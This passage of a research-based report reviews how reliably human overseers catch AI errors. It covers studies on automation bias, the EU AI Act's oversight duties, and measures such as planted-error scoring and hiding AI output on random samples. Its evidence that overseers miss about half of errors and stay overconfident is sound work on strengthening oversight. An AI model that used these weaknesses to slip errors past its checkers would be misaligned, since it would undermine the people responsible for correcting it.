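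In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested a more experienced group of 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each saw short functions with an AI-written assertion, a line of code stating a condition that the function's result must meet. Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Programming experience made no detectable difference, although in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%.

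Outside programming, *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

These rates show how much an overseer's rejection should change the estimated chance of error. The last two columns assume that 5% of outputs are wrong and that people catch the same share of errors as they did in the experiments, where errors were much more common.

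| Overseers | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Chance of error after rejection | Chance of error after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 49% | 26% | 9% | 3.5% |
| Teaching experts | 44% | 10% | 19% | 3.2% |

The two groups caught similar shares of the errors, but the teaching experts' objections are much stronger evidence of an error because they seldom objected to correct output. Even so, the probability that an output they rejected is wrong is just under the 20% threshold in the escalation example. An overseer in either group who felt 80% sure that a rejected output was wrong would be far too confident.

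Better displays don't necessarily help overseers judge whether an AI is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Kaufman and colleagues found that adding comments to explain assertions didn't help either. Comments that omitted one of an assertion's conditions made people more confident than no comment did, and less accurate than exact comments did.

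Explanations helped in one experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 people solved logic problems from a law school admission test. The AI was right on six problems out of ten. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also read its explanations got 72.5%, more than the AI. The explanations may have helped because readers can check a written argument about a logic problem step by step. Even with explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

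*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few of these studies that collected probability estimates. In it, 192 laypeople answered hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They knew that the AI, an older language model, was usually but not always right. After questioning it, they typically gave its original answer an 81% chance of being right, when the true figure was 75%. That implies a 19% chance of error, just below the threshold in the example, when the real chance was 25%.

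The overseers could still tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, since they moved toward its answer about half as far on the log-odds scale when it was wrong as when it was right. But their final answers were right 71% of the time, less often than the AI's. In a second study, people who checked a language model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

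Experts may be less prone to automation bias when they do their own kind of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that the four studies in its collection that found no automation bias all used domain experts on suitable tasks, while most of those that found it used online workers. But the radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment often followed wrong suggestions, even though they were also doing familiar work.

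### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require providers, the organizations that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Article 26(2) requires the organizations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

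These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education and asylum. For AI built into regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the rules partly because technical standards were missing, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

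The wording requires little if providers can meet it with a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should require measures that actually reduce automation bias, because the Act demands effective oversight. They also warn that a provider anxious to comply could overcorrect by encouraging overseers to distrust correct output. Enforcement would be hard too, because one bad approval can't prove automation bias. A court would probably need experts to examine records such as how long each approval took. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers took an average of 97 seconds to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to catch one, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion about any single decision.

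No one has clearly shown that awareness alone helps, either. The closest evidence is the trial of 44 physicians trained in AI literacy, but it had no untrained comparison group. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given some erroneous advice scored 14 percentage points lower than those whose advice had no planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

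Warning people about a specific flaw in an AI may not help either. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who learned that an AI was overconfident became no more accurate. A fair test of Article 14's approach would randomly warn some overseers about automation bias and compare how well warned and unwarned overseers separate right outputs from wrong ones.

Effort may matter more than awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labeling task and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. An organization can make rejecting a suggestion as quick as approving it, which is easier than fixing a bias.

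### Five ways to keep the overseer's judgment separate

Organizations could do more than warn overseers. The evidence for most of the alternatives is indirect.

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgment before seeing the AI's | Reduces over-reliance, but with no clear gain in accuracy | Repeats work the AI has done |
| Hide the AI's output on a random sample | Mostly a simulation | Slower work on those cases, and disagreements to settle |
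| Score overseers on cases with known answers | Shows who catches errors, with only hints that it improves them | Realistic test cases |
| Correct their probabilities statistically | Good for forecasts, little for oversight | Many outcomes, and a new correction for each new AI |
| Work regularly without AI | Depends on disputed evidence of skill loss | Loses the AI's help on those cases |

An overseer must see an output to estimate the chance that it is wrong, but can record that estimate before seeing the AI's stated confidence. In the example, the 30% estimate would stay on file even if the overseer later lowered it to 13%, and the organization could escalate based on the 30%. Alternatively, the overseer can answer the original question before seeing the AI's answer, so that a disagreement between the two answers serves as the warning sign.

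*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces that made people think for themselves reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less. The veterinary radiologists who judged first were less swayed by the AI's red triangle but not clearly more accurate. Judging first can take as much time as the AI saves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI that graded tests began by grading all the tests themselves.

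Hiding the output on a random sample is much less burdensome. With 10,000 cases and a 5% sample, overseers would judge 500 without the AI. If 5% of the AI's outputs are wrong, the organization could estimate that rate with a standard error of about one percentage point. Where the overseer and the AI disagree, it would need a third opinion or a later outcome, because the overseer may be wrong. To avoid depriving anyone of good advice, it could reveal the AI's answer after the overseer records a judgment.

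The closest evidence comes from *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food-assistance payments. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their error target by reviewing AI flags alone, and 25 met it by combining this with ordinary review. Combining the two still helped when the AI flagged all such errors (27 jurisdictions compared with 21), because ordinary review also finds kinds of error that the AI can't detect. The simulation assumes that human reviewers work as expected, so it shows how much a separate check could help but doesn't test whether people would achieve that benefit.

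Random samples often miss rare failures. If a type of failure affects one case in 1,000, a random sample of 500 cases has about a 39% chance of including at least one.

Planted errors avoid this problem because the organization chooses them. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes that people first establish the right answer independently, then introduce one known error and see whether the check finds it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that the score has to count false alarms as well as catches, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. Scoring individuals precisely takes many cases, because with 25 planted errors, an overseer's catch rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

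Scoring overseers might also improve their performance. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects before they saw their results and 51% afterward. The study had no group without feedback, so practice may explain the gain, and participants' confidence did not become better at separating good code from bad. Any extra alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct output came in between, though that second group had only six people. If the effect is real, testing overseers every few months would do little to keep them alert.

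Statistical correction worked well for the Canadian analysts' forecasts, but those forecasts already separated likely events from unlikely ones. The programmers' confidence hardly differed between right and wrong judgments, and no formula can recover a difference that isn't there. An organization can test for one by fitting past cases to

$$\text{log-odds of error} = a + b \times (\text{AI's log-odds}) + c \times (\text{overseer's log-odds})$$

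If $c$ is close to zero, the overseer's number adds little to the AI's. Averaging in the example assumes that $a$ is zero and that $b$ and $c$ are both one half, but the data might support quite different weights. Estimating the weights takes a lot of data because errors are rare. With an error rate of 5%, an organization needs 2,000 scored cases to observe about 100 errors, and an update to the AI could make the results obsolete. The formula could also include checking time, but overseers who knew this might just leave the window open longer.

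Regular work without AI is meant to preserve the skill that all the other measures depend on. The colonoscopy study that prompted the idea is disputed, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence for skill loss as a single contested observational study plus small or correlational findings. But an organization that hides the AI's output on a random sample of cases already gives its experts some of this practice.

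### When the overseer is less accurate than the AI

All these measures make sense only if a separate human judgment is worth having. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* challenges this, arguing that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI together. Recchia and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments. When the AI was better than the people, combining the two usually produced worse results than using the AI alone.

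The teaching experts' figures show how this can happen. At their rates, an overseer reviewing 1,000 outputs with 50 errors would flag 22 of the errors and 95 correct outputs. If the overseer replaced all 117 with their own answers and was right 80% of the time, they would fix about 18 errors and introduce 19. If they escalated the 117 to a more reliable reviewer instead, the 95 false alarms would take up time but add no errors. The objection is much stronger against overseers who can overrule the AI on their own than against those who can only ask for another review.

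The usual reply is that a separate judgment is useful for rare or novel failures. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of 980 familiar cases and 40% of 20 unfamiliar ones, but states a 2% chance of error for all of them. That estimate is about right on average but doesn't show which cases are riskier. An overseer who is right 80% of the time would be much worse than the AI overall but better on the unfamiliar cases. By escalating just those 20, the overseer would catch 8 of the AI's roughly 18 errors.

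This works only if the overseer can recognize an unfamiliar case, and there is little evidence that people can. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) that used three tasks, in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone, even on cases unlike its training data. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people using a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Those people had probably answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, so their advantage came from knowledge the model lacked and would shrink as models learned more.

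A doctor who has examined the patient has information that an AI won't gain by getting better at reading X-rays. An overseer who sees only the X-ray and the AI's report has to find the AI's errors using the same evidence that misled it.
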